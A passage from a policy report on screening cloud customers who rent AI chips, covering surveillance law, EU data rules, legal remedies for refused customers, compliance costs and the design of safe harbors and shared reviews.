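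The 2024 law was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress passed two short extensions, the second for 45 days (WYSU, 2026). Section 702 then lapsed on 12 June, along with the wider definition of a provider. But collection continues. The surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of it in March, and existing orders to providers remain in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court can still hold a provider in contempt for disobeying these orders. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

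*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters want to revive the section through the annual defense bill before the new Congress meets, and that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform it. Civil liberties groups want to require warrants for searches of Americans' messages, but this would not protect a customer in Singapore.

Section 702 would let the NSA read the Singapore company's email if the agency already had a reason to target the company. It doesn't let a provider report a suspicion on its own initiative, and it wouldn't give BIS a register of customers. If Congress doesn't renew Section 702, the agencies will generally need an individual court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A front company for the army would meet that standard, but a private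 Chinese technology group that wanted more chips might not.

### What Europe allows

Suppose the Singapore company instead rents chips from an American provider's Irish subsidiary, and BIS sends the provider a subpoena. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people rather than companies, so it covers the names of the company's directors, owners and staff but not the company's own name.

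Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a provider needs a legal ground to disclose personal data. It can rely on a legal obligation only if the obligation comes from EU or member state law, so an American subpoena doesn't count. It might claim a legitimate interest in reporting a particular suspected crime. But in a 2023 case about Facebook's owner, Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a commercial company can't in principle rely on that ground for the general purpose of sharing data with law enforcement.

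Sending the data to Washington may also violate the GDPR. Under article 48, a foreign court's or agency's demand is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Other grounds for a transfer exist, but they are narrow. The provider may have to choose between American penalties and a European fine of up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider ask an American judge to weigh such a conflict, but only if the demand is for content and the foreign country has a particular kind of agreement with the United States.

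Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has applied a similar rule to non-personal data held by cloud companies. If no international agreement covers a foreign demand, the demand must, among other things, be specific, for example by showing a link to particular suspects. A request for all customers' data would probably fail.

EU law also limits the data that governments can demand for themselves. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down an EU directive that made phone and internet companies keep data about everybody's communications. In 2020 it accepted that a state facing a serious threat to national security could order companies to keep such data for a limited period, and it set looser limits on keeping basic identity data. But in a British case decided the same day, it ruled out a general duty to send traffic and location data to the intelligence agencies. The judges were thus more willing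 to let companies keep data on everyone than to let the state collect it. Still, in 2022 the court upheld an EU law that requires airlines to send governments data on passengers, after reading strict limits into it. Nobody has tested the communications rulings on chip rentals.

In 2012 the German Constitutional Court accepted that officials could retrieve subscriber data, such as the name behind a phone number, from telecom companies. But it required two legal bases, one that allows the company to release the data and another that allows the agency to obtain it. It also rejected the rule on access to passwords and PINs, because officials could get them even when they had no power to use them. In 2020 it struck down the revised rules because they set the threshold for access too low. To get the data, an agency generally needs a specific danger in the individual case if it is trying to prevent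 harm, or an initial suspicion of a crime if it is prosecuting. Under these rulings, a German agency could look up a suspected front company but couldn't search through a provider's customers to find one.

### Which designs the law permits

| Design | Stored Communications Act | Fourth Amendment | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider judges and tells nobody | Allowed | Not involved, unless the state pushes the provider to search content | Allowed, within data protection rules |
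| Targeted lookup | Allowed with a subpoena for identity data; usage logs need a court order | Allowed, if the provider can contest the demand | Allowed for European agencies with a specific reason; American agencies usually need a treaty |
| Threshold reports | Need the customer's consent or a new statute | Probably allowed | A European law could probably require them; an American rule couldn't by itself |
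| Bulk transfer | Needs a new statute | Doubtful, but no higher court has ruled on it | Very doubtful |

Congress has already made an exception to the Stored Communications Act for reports of child abuse images, and it could add one for large chip rentals. That would settle whether data centers in the United States can report those rentals, but a Malaysian or Thai company would still have to check whether its own country's law lets it name its customers to BIS.

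## What can a customer do who is refused?

A refused customer's remedies depend on who made the decision. If a provider turns the fictional Singapore company away on its own judgment, the company can rely only on its contract and ordinary business law, and an applicant that never opened an account has no contract. If an American agency decides, the company may be able to claim a right to notice, reasons and a chance to reply under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which binds the government but not private companies.

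### When the provider decides

After Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, Parler asked a federal court in Seattle to make Amazon restore its service, claiming breach of contract, an antitrust conspiracy and interference with its business. Judge Barbara Rothstein denied the request ten days after the shutdown, in *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021). Parler argued that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach, but she held that Amazon did not have to use that clause in an urgent case. She accepted that Parler might collapse, but Parler had admitted that money could make up for much of the harm.

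Amazon had warned Parler several times, and Parler did not deny that its users' posts broke Amazon's rules, according to the law professor Eric Goldman's blog post *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*. The judge did not dismiss the underlying claims, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler*. Parler could therefore still have sought damages, though cloud contracts commonly cap them at about a year's fees. Parler found another host and was back online after about five weeks.

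Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, got its service back much faster. The European Union sanctioned it in July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13 percent of it, and Microsoft then cut off Nayara's services. Employees lost Outlook and Teams, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara said it also could not reach its own data, although it had paid for its licenses in full (The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025).

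Nayara filed a petition under India's arbitration law, arguing that Microsoft had broken its contract. The Delhi High Court issued notice to Microsoft, which restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing (WorldECR, 2025). Nayara withdrew its petition (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*), so no judge decided whether the shutdown was lawful, although Nayara described the result as a ruling in its favor. A big refiner suing at home has leverage that an eight-month-old start-up lacks, especially if the start-up's contract makes it sue in the provider's chosen court.

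American law generally lets businesses choose their customers. One exception is a civil rights law of 1866 that forbids refusing a contract because of race. An American start-up that a provider turned away because its founders had Chinese names could sue under that law. But the Supreme Court held in 2020 that such a plaintiff must prove it would have got the contract if not for race. A provider that could point to an untraceable holding company behind the start-up would have an easy defense.

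The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies, including cloud providers, to give a customer in the EU a "statement of reasons" when they suspend its account because its content is illegal or breaks their terms. The statement must cover the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated tools and how to challenge the decision. The act also requires an internal complaints system, but only for online platforms that spread users' content to the public, so this requirement does not apply to ordinary cloud hosting.

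The reasons requirement seems to miss the cases that matter most here. It doesn't cover a provider that closes an account because it can't identify the owner, since the provider isn't objecting to the customer's content. It also doesn't help an applicant whom the provider never accepted.

### When the government decides

In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out what the government owes a company it has judged a security risk. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind farm projects, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the court held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure under the Constitution, as Crowell & Moring's *Appeals Court Finds Foreign Investor Due More Process Than CFIUS Provided* (2014) explains. Because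 Ralls already owned the projects, the government had to notify it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

The government then handed over a large amount of unclassified material and withheld parts of only two documents, according to Mondaq's *US government produces unclassified documents in litigation regarding CFIUS review*. A cloud customer would have a weaker claim than Ralls because it doesn't own the chips, and a company that has only applied to rent them has no property interest in them for the government to take.

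In August 2026 the same court, the D.C. Circuit, extended the right to a company that had lost no property. The Defense Department publishes an annual list of "Chinese military companies", which can't win certain federal contracts, grants and loans. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars argued that the department should have shown it the evidence before listing it, and the court agreed. The court held that a company is entitled to due process when a public label damages its reputation and also takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for government work. Hesai did not have to name a contract it had lost.

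The drone maker DJI had lost a similar argument four days earlier in the D.C. Circuit's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). Its lawyers argued only that the label had shut it out of its business. The court pointed out that DJI was still the market leader, and lost customers alone were not enough. If a provider refused the Singapore company after a government warning, the company might lose $13 million worth of computing without that counting as being shut out of its business, since it could rent elsewhere.

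The Defense Department had warned that advance notice would let companies hide their links to Beijing by moving assets or concealing their owners. The judges rejected this argument in Hesai's case because the department could not explain how notice would help a publicly traded company that was already on the list. They did not rule out the argument where officials can show a specific danger, and cited a case in which the government seized a yacht without warning because the owner could have sailed it away. An agency would have a similarly good reason to act before notifying a front company, which is much more like the yacht because its owners could replace it within weeks.

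Hesai also stayed on the list while the department reconsidered, so it won only a chance to argue its case. WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug-services company, won more by challenging the department's evidence. A judge temporarily blocked its listing after finding all three of the department's reasons factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). He did so under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions.

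In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit gave the government more freedom over when to notify a company it excludes. The Defense Department, now renamed the Department of War, had excluded Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, from its supply chain under a law that lets officials delay notice when national security is urgent. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court held that prompt notice and a chance to reply after the exclusion were enough. In August, a federal judge in California had reached the opposite result on related measures against the company, finding no urgency that could excuse skipping notice. The judge also found that officials had misunderstood the technology, which the company could easily have explained beforehand. Anthropic was a supplier rather than a customer, but an agency could make the same kind of mistake when it judges a customer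 from technical records. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the September case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Secret evidence

An agency that relies on an intercepted call can't show it to the customer. Lawsuits over the No Fly List produced a compromise for secret evidence of this kind. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon held that the government could not keep 13 American citizens and permanent residents off planes without telling them whether they were on the list and why. The government then began telling Americans it had barred from boarding that they were on the list and, where it could, giving them an unclassified summary of its reasons. In 2019 an appeals court upheld the new procedure, although some plaintiffs had received only part of the reasons.

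A judge can also read the secret evidence in private. In DJI's case, the department had blacked out every word of its explanation of how the company contributed to China's defense industry, except the heading. A lower court upheld the finding anyway, using facts elsewhere in the public record. The D.C. Circuit reversed that part of the ruling because judges can't guess at an agency's reasons or supply their own. The lower court may now read the classified version and decide whether DJI's lawyers may see any of it.

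### Getting off the Entity List

A company on the Entity List has fewer options. The BIS (2008) rule that expanded the grounds for listing also gave every listed company an explicit right to ask for removal. The company writes in English to the chair of the End-User Review Committee and explains why it should be removed. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews the request before the committee receives it, which can take longer than the 30 calendar days the committee then has to decide. The committee must approve the request unanimously, and the restrictions stay in force until the government publishes the removal. The procedure doesn't give the company a hearing or a right to see the evidence.

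Some requests for changes to the list succeed. BIS removed several Chinese entries in November 2025 after reviewing additional information (BIS, 2025). But a company can have trouble even if only its address is listed, and then only the owner or operator of the address may ask BIS for a change. If the Singapore company had its registered office at a listed address, it would have to persuade its landlord to make the request, or find a seller willing to apply for a license in its name.

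The courts offer little help, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export control law from the Administrative Procedure Act. WuXi AppTec's argument would therefore fail against an Entity List decision. Changji Esquel, a textile company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, faced this obstacle when it challenged the Commerce Department's decision to list it for using forced labor, which it denied. It argued that the law allowed Commerce to list companies over matters such as weapons and terrorism, but not human rights.

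In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit could review only whether the Commerce Department had plainly broken a clear and mandatory limit on its powers. The court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate throw in American football that rarely works. The company lost because Commerce could rely on a broad power to take other necessary steps. The judges also doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could ever be enough to win such a claim.

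A refused customer might still have a constitutional claim, as Ralls did. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin practice of posting a person's name in liquor stores to forbid sales to them, and the Entity List works in much the same way against companies. But the government would have a strong reply, because the Court said in 1933 that nobody has a vested right to trade with the United States.

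### Customers without American ties

A foreign company may have no constitutional claim. The D.C. Circuit held in 1999 that a foreign organization with no property or presence in the United States has no due process rights. In 2020 the Supreme Court said that foreigners outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution.

Fairly modest ties to the United States can be enough to let a foreigner sue. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian who had spent four years as a doctoral student at Stanford, learned in 2005 that she could not fly back to California. An appeals court let her sue because her studies had given her a significant voluntary connection to the United States. In 2014, after eight years of litigation, a judge found that an FBI agent had put her on the No Fly List by ticking the wrong boxes on a form.

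The Singapore company might argue that its account and the data it stores in Virginia are property in the United States, but no court seems to have decided whether they are. If the same provider served it from Malaysia, it would have almost no basis for that argument. The November 2026 remote access rule mainly affects customers served from outside the United States. When BIS refuses a license under that rule, it deals with the provider that applied, so the customer depends on the provider to pass on the reasons and to decide that the order is worth fighting for. The EU's courts are more open. Any company on an EU sanctions list can challenge its listing there, and in 2008 the Court of Justice ruled for a Saudi businessman because the EU had never told him the evidence against him.

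### When an official leans on the provider

Officials sometimes persuade a company to drop a customer without ordering it to. In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County in Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop processing payments for Backpage, a website that carried sex advertisements. Both did so within days. Dart had no power to regulate card companies, but an appeals court still ordered him to stop because he had used the threat of his office to suppress speech. Backpage's chief executive, though, pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2018.

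The Supreme Court took the same view in NRA v. Vullo (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's top insurance regulator had told the insurer Lloyd's she would go easy on other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, was unconstitutional coercion. Courts consider the official's wording and power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. A provider waiting for BIS to license its next shipment of chips would probably take even a polite phone call from the agency seriously. But an appeals court held in 2025 that the regulator in the NRA's case was immune from paying damages.

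Both cases depended on free speech, while the Singapore company's problem is its owner. Payday lenders, which make small short-term loans, instead made a due process claim when they sued federal bank regulators in 2014 for allegedly pressing banks to close their accounts. A judge allowed the claim to proceed, but the lenders settled in 2019, before the court made a final ruling on the alleged pressure.

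To bring any such claim, a customer has to learn that an official was involved, and secrecy rules can prevent that. A bank employee who reveals a suspicious activity report can face prosecution, and the bank must withhold the report even if the customer requests it in a lawsuit. The customer can get ordinary account records but not the report that might explain why the account was closed. If Congress copied this secrecy for cloud reports, a provider that had reported the Singapore company might tell it only that the refusal was a "business decision", whether or not the company had any connection to a crime.

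### Testing four safeguards on the Singapore company

Lawsuits are usually too slow for someone who needs chips for six months.

| Company | Who cut it off | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nayara | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | Service restored without a ruling | 2 days after the court's notice |
| Parler | Amazon | Request for restoration denied | 10 days |
| Anthropic | Department of War | Exclusion upheld; rehearing requested | Almost 7 months |
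| Hesai | Defense Department | Won the right to reply, still listed | 22 months from its second listing |
| Changji Esquel | Commerce Department | Lost | 2 years |

A provider or agency could do more for the customer by handling complaints quickly itself.

A provider could give a refused customer its reasons. American lenders must tell people they refuse why, or tell them they can ask. Britain goes further for bank accounts opened since late April 2026. A bank must generally give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing one, with exceptions for suspected serious crime. A provider that refused the Singapore company could explain that it couldn't identify the individual behind the holding company. An honest start-up could respond with a shareholder register, while a front company would learn little, because every careful provider asks the same question. If the real reason was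 secret evidence, such as an intercepted call, the company would need somebody independent to check it. Some British courts use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the person without telling them what it is.

An appeal needs a deadline. The Entity List committee has thirty days, but waiting that long would use up a sixth of the rental. Most providers would also rent the chips to somebody else rather than hold them idle, since 1,024 chips at $3 per chip-hour earn about $2.2 million in 30 days. A ten-day limit would be more realistic for a question about ownership papers, with a longer one for disputes that involve intelligence.

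The provider could offer limited service during the review, letting the company use 128 of the 1,024 chips for 30 days and renting out the rest. That is about 92,000 chip-hours, or 2 percent of the order, which could keep an honest start-up's engineers working but would give a front company very little. The 128 chips would total about 2 million TPP, far below the November rule's license threshold. Limited service doesn't suit suspected hackers, who may need only one server. It makes more sense to suspend their accounts at once and restore them if the suspicion proves wrong.

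If the doubts arose in the fifth month, it would be hard to decide what to do with the finished work. Nayara's complaint about losing its own data shows how much a sudden cutoff can hurt. But if the Singapore company were a front, the model it had trained would be what the embargoed buyer wanted. The provider could keep the files safe and release them only after the review.

**Correcting mistaken identity.** The credit bureau TransUnion once marked thousands of Americans as possible matches for names on a Treasury sanctions list after comparing only first and last names. One of them, Sergio Ramirez, could not buy a car in his own name in 2011. American travelers repeatedly confused with someone on a watchlist can apply for a redress number to put on their bookings. A cloud customer could use its company registration number to distinguish itself in the same way, if agencies and providers recorded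 the correction where other providers could find it. This would help the Singapore company only if its problem was a similar name. If its investors were honest but insisted on staying anonymous, there would be no error to correct, and the company would have to choose between their money and the chips.

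## What does judging customers cost, and how much of it is done twice?

Even the high published estimates for a thorough customer check are only a few thousand dollars. A $4,500 check would be about 0.03 percent of the price of the fictional Singapore company's $13 million order, but almost 19 years of bills for someone renting a $20-a-month server. So arguments about cost mostly concern small customers and small providers. The total cost also depends on how often several companies check the same customer.

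### What Commerce expected providers to spend

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated the cost of its 2024 proposed identification rule without knowing how many companies the rule would cover. Its low estimate counted 25 core providers. Its high estimate added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although BIS thought most of them did not resell IaaS. It assumed that each company would open 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking, and that each check would take a manager 20 minutes. At $118 an hour including overhead, each check would cost $39.

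| Work for one provider | How often | BIS estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | Once | $1,806 |
| Writing an identification program | Once | $9,440 |
| Teaching foreign resellers the rule | Once, if it has any | $15,730 |
| Checking new foreign customers | Every year | $3,894 to $38,940 |
| Updating the program | Every year | $4,872 to $39,624 |
| Certifying the program to Commerce | Every year | $1,729 to $3,617 |
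| Handling reports on resellers and AI training | Every year, if it has any | $4,084 to $11,000 |

The estimated total for the whole industry ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year, mostly because the number of companies is uncertain. In the high estimate, updating the programs costs $72.8 million, slightly more than the $71.5 million for checking customers, so much of the expense would come from maintaining 1,837 separate programs.

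BIS counted only the hours of managers and lawyers, leaving out software, secure storage and lost sales. It also said it lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits, so its analysis can't show whether the rule would have been worth the money.

### Why the bank figures are so much higher

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought the estimate was far too low. It said the rule's definition of IaaS better matches the Census Bureau category that includes web hosting, which has over 17,000 firms. If each firm spent about $93,000 a year, the average in BIS's high estimate, the total would be about $1.6 billion a year. But many of those firms presumably sell nothing that a hacker could use to run an attack.

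The Coalition also cited a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, a company that sells compliance software. Banks told Fenergo that one customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. Nearly all had between 500 and 3,000 people working on customer verification, and most did 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. Even a team of 500 doing 4,000 reviews a month would have about 20 hours of staff time for each, sixty times what BIS assumed.

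The two sets of figures describe different work. BIS averaged over every new foreign account, including individuals who rent one small server, and counted only the identity check. A global bank's clients include corporate groups with subsidiaries in several countries, and the bank also checks where their money comes from and assesses how risky they are. The 31 to 210 days are calendar time, much of it probably spent waiting for documents, while the 20 minutes are working time. Fenergo also benefits if banks believe manual reviews are slow and expensive.

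BIS gave no evidence for its 20-minute figure. ITIF expected that providers would have to inspect identity documents and business registrations by hand, remotely and in many languages.

A realistic average would include both simple and difficult customers. If 95 percent of foreign customers needed only the $39 check and 5 percent needed a review costing $2,500, the middle of the banks' range, the average would be about $162. That is about four times BIS's figure, and the difficult customers would account for more than three-quarters of the total cost.

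### Three providers, one customer

Many companies rent from more than one provider. If 10,000 foreign customers each used three providers and every provider judged its own customers, the industry would carry out 30,000 reviews. Those reviews would cost $1.17 million at $39 each, or between $15 million and $135 million at the bank figures.

An agency could judge each customer once, which would remove two thirds of the analysis. But every provider would still have to check at sign-up that the applicant is the company the agency judged. In the table, the $39 check counts as this sign-up work, which all three providers must do, and the rest of each review counts as analysis that the agency does once.

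| Cost of a full review | Each provider judges | Agency judges once | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $39 | $1.17 million | $1.17 million | None |
| $500 | $15 million | $5.8 million | $9.2 million |
| $4,500 | $135 million | $45.8 million | $89.2 million |

If BIS's $39 estimate was right, a single judge would save nothing, because that amount covers only the work that providers must repeat anyway. If the banks' experience is a better guide, the saving is 61 to 66 percent. That saving would shrink if customers used fewer providers. With an average of 1.2 providers per customer, a single judge would remove only a sixth of the analysis. A front company that used a different name at each provider would also need a new review each time.

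Most of the remaining cost would move to the government. At $102.30 an hour, the rate BIS used for its own staff in 2024, the agency's share, $4.6 million to $44.6 million, would pay for roughly 25 to 240 full-time officials. BIS had planned on far fewer for the 2024 proposal. It estimated the government's cost at $409,200, though its formula (500 notifications, two officials, ten hours each) comes to about $1.02 million. U.S. law bars BIS from charging for license applications, so taxpayers would pay for similar reviews unless Congress allowed a fee.

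Duplicate reviews add expense but needn't delay the customer, because three providers can do them at the same time. With one agency, every provider waits in the same queue. If the agency were as slow as the banks, the Singapore company would wait at least a month, and possibly longer than the six months for which it wanted the chips. Once the agency had answered, though, a second provider could accept the company almost immediately.

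### Duplication along the supply chain

The November 2026 remote access rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security creates another kind of repetition, because a server maker and a data center may both have to investigate the same customer. Each firm is legally responsible for its own transaction, so it has little reason to rely on another firm's findings.

For a customer who passes the rule's threshold alone, a $4,500 review is a minor expense, about 0.3 percent of one month's bill for 758 H200 chips. But if BIS counts a data center's Chinese customers together, the operator might have to review even a customer who rents one chip for about $2,200 a month, and the review would cost more than two months' rent. BIS could avoid this by leaving very small customers out of the total.

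### Why small providers pay more

A provider pays about the same to write and update its program whether it has a hundred new customers or a hundred thousand, while the cost of checks rises with each customer. A large provider can therefore have a very low fixed cost per customer.

The size of the fixed cost is disputed. BIS's figures for reading the rule and writing a program come to $11,246. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, one of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million, because most sign-up systems collect only billing information. A provider would have to hire a verification company, rebuild its sign-up process to include the new checks and store sensitive documents securely for years.

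The next table shows each set-up cost spread over ten years, plus BIS's low estimate for yearly updates and certification ($6,601) and $39 for each check.

| New foreign customers a year | Cost per customer, BIS set-up figure | Cost per customer, $1 million set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $116 | $1,105 |
| 1,000 | $47 | $146 |
| 100,000 | $39 | $40 |

For a small host whose customers pay $240 a year, the check alone would cost almost half of a new customer's first-year payments by BIS's figure, and more than four years of payments by the Coalition's. That host would probably stop accepting foreign customers.

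Banks show the same pattern, though less strongly. The GAO study that surveyed investigators about bank reports also estimated that 11 banks each spent between about $14,000 and about $21 million complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018. Compliance took about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. Eleven banks are too few to represent the industry, and a small local bank may know its customers personally, unlike a small web host with customers in 60 countries.

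Neoclouds have fewer customers, each paying much more, so the cost per check matters less to them than the cost of employing people who can do the checks. A neocloud that rents out 4,000 H200s at $3 per chip-hour takes in at most $105 million a year. Three compliance specialists at an illustrative $200,000 each would cost 0.6 percent of that. A team of 500, the size of the smaller teams in the bank survey, would cost Microsoft less than 0.04 percent of its revenue at $200,000 each. The neocloud can afford three specialists, but recruiting people who can read a Chinese company register may be harder, and three people can't investigate many difficult customers at once.

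### Exempting small providers or small customers

The simplest relief would be to exempt small providers. BIS rejected this in 2024, even though it believed that four large providers dominated the market and that about 99 percent of the resellers it counted had fewer than 500 employees. It argued that hackers could attack through exempt companies. That is a good reason, because hackers choose their provider and would choose an exempt one.

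For large AI orders, a threshold based on the size of the order avoids this problem, since a buyer who wants 1,000 chips would place the same size order with any provider. It also concentrates spending on the customers who bring in the most revenue. At the reporting threshold of 76 H200s suggested earlier, a $4,500 review would cost less than 3 percent of the first month's bill. Reviewing 2,000 large renters that thoroughly would cost $9 million. A 20-minute check on a million ordinary customers would cost $39 million, and investigators would probably learn less from it about who controls the large orders.

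The government has used thresholds to ease license requirements before. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let limited amounts of computing power go to most countries under a license exception, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The government never enforced the rule, so nobody learned how many buyers would have adjusted their orders to stay under the limit.

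### What a safe harbor should require

A safe harbor is a promise not to penalize a company that takes certain steps, even if a bad customer gets through. It saves money because a provider knows when it may stop checking. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expects that without one, careful companies will collect far more information than they need.

The Coalition's proposals would save a great deal, mainly by removing the checks. Products sold mainly to individuals and small businesses would be exempt. For other products, a provider could treat a customer as American based on an American internet address, a billing address or the customer's own word. For a foreign company, the provider would satisfy the ownership requirement by asking for the owners' names at least twice around sign-up and again every year. The Singapore company could ignore the requests and keep its 1,024 chips, and the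 provider would still have complied. A hacker could pass as American by using an American internet address, a trick that NSTAC, the industry panel, warned about.

A better safe harbor would reward steps that produce evidence. For a large order, the provider might have to check the company register, get documents that trace every owner back to a named person, and confirm that the payment came from the customer's own bank account. If the documents didn't lead to a named person, the provider would have to ask an agency or refuse the order. This would take more work than sending two emails, but the provider would know when it had done enough.

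ITIF proposed sorting providers into groups instead. Those with good security records would get broad exemptions that Commerce couldn't easily take away, and Commerce would place extra duties on those that did too little. This would spare many honest firms, but officials would first have to find out which firms belonged in which group.

Safe harbors can also reduce duplication. American banks may rely on another regulated institution's identity check of a shared customer if doing so is reasonable and the other institution certifies its program every year under a contract. A bank that meets these conditions isn't responsible for the other's mistakes. Cloud providers could likewise rely on each other's checks of customers who agree to it, though the arrangement could raise antitrust questions. Small hosts could also share a program. The 2024 proposal would have let a provider adopt another's,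 but BIS assumed that every company would write its own and estimated the combined cost at $17.3 million in the high case.

### One verdict for every provider

An agency could also issue a clearance that every provider accepts. BIS already collects some of the information this would require, because exporters submit lists of remote users under the January 2026 license rule. If BIS kept its conclusion about each user, it would not have to start over when a second exporter listed the same company.

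The AI Diffusion Rule would have applied this idea to providers by letting certain companies from the United States and allied countries obtain one authorization to build data centers anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries. Approving a few dozen operators once takes much less work than approving their customers, but it leaves the operators to judge each customer.

A clearance that every provider accepted would be worth buying. Criminals already trade in verified cloud accounts, and an embargoed customer could buy a small company that BIS had cleared and keep its name. The clearance would therefore have to expire, perhaps after a year, and lapse when control of the company changed. Each renewal would offset some of the saving from avoiding duplicate checks.

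### What a second reviewer can catch

Repeating a review has some value, because a second reviewer may notice what the first missed. How much it helps depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose that each reviewer, whether a provider or an agency, has a 50 percent chance of exposing a front company and a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing an honest one, and that different reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

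| Arrangement | Front company gets chips from someone | Honest company gets chips from someone |
|---|---|---|
| Agency judges once for everyone | 50% | 95% |
| Three providers judge separately | 87.5% | Almost 100% |
| Three providers judge, and one refusal binds all | 12.5% | 86% |

When three providers judge customers separately, the extra reviews help a front company because it needs only one provider to approve it by mistake. They also protect honest customers, who can go to another provider if one wrongly refuses them. When one provider's refusal binds the others, a front company has to fool all three, but an honest customer is nearly three times as likely to end up with no chips as it would be under a single agency. A front company that must split its order among all three providers is in a weaker position, because each one might notice it.

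In practice, reviewers' mistakes are related. If three providers check the same company register, they will all accept a well-forged shareholder list, so the second and third reviews will add little. A second reviewer is most useful when it has different evidence, for example when one provider sees the customer's bank account and another sees its engineers' logins.

Reviewing only the doubtful customers a second time would keep much of the benefit. In the example of 10,000 customers, giving everyone a second and third review at $2,500 each would cost $50 million. Giving the most doubtful 5 percent one second review would cost $1.25 million. But the first reviewer would choose those customers, so a front company that raised no doubts would never get a second review.
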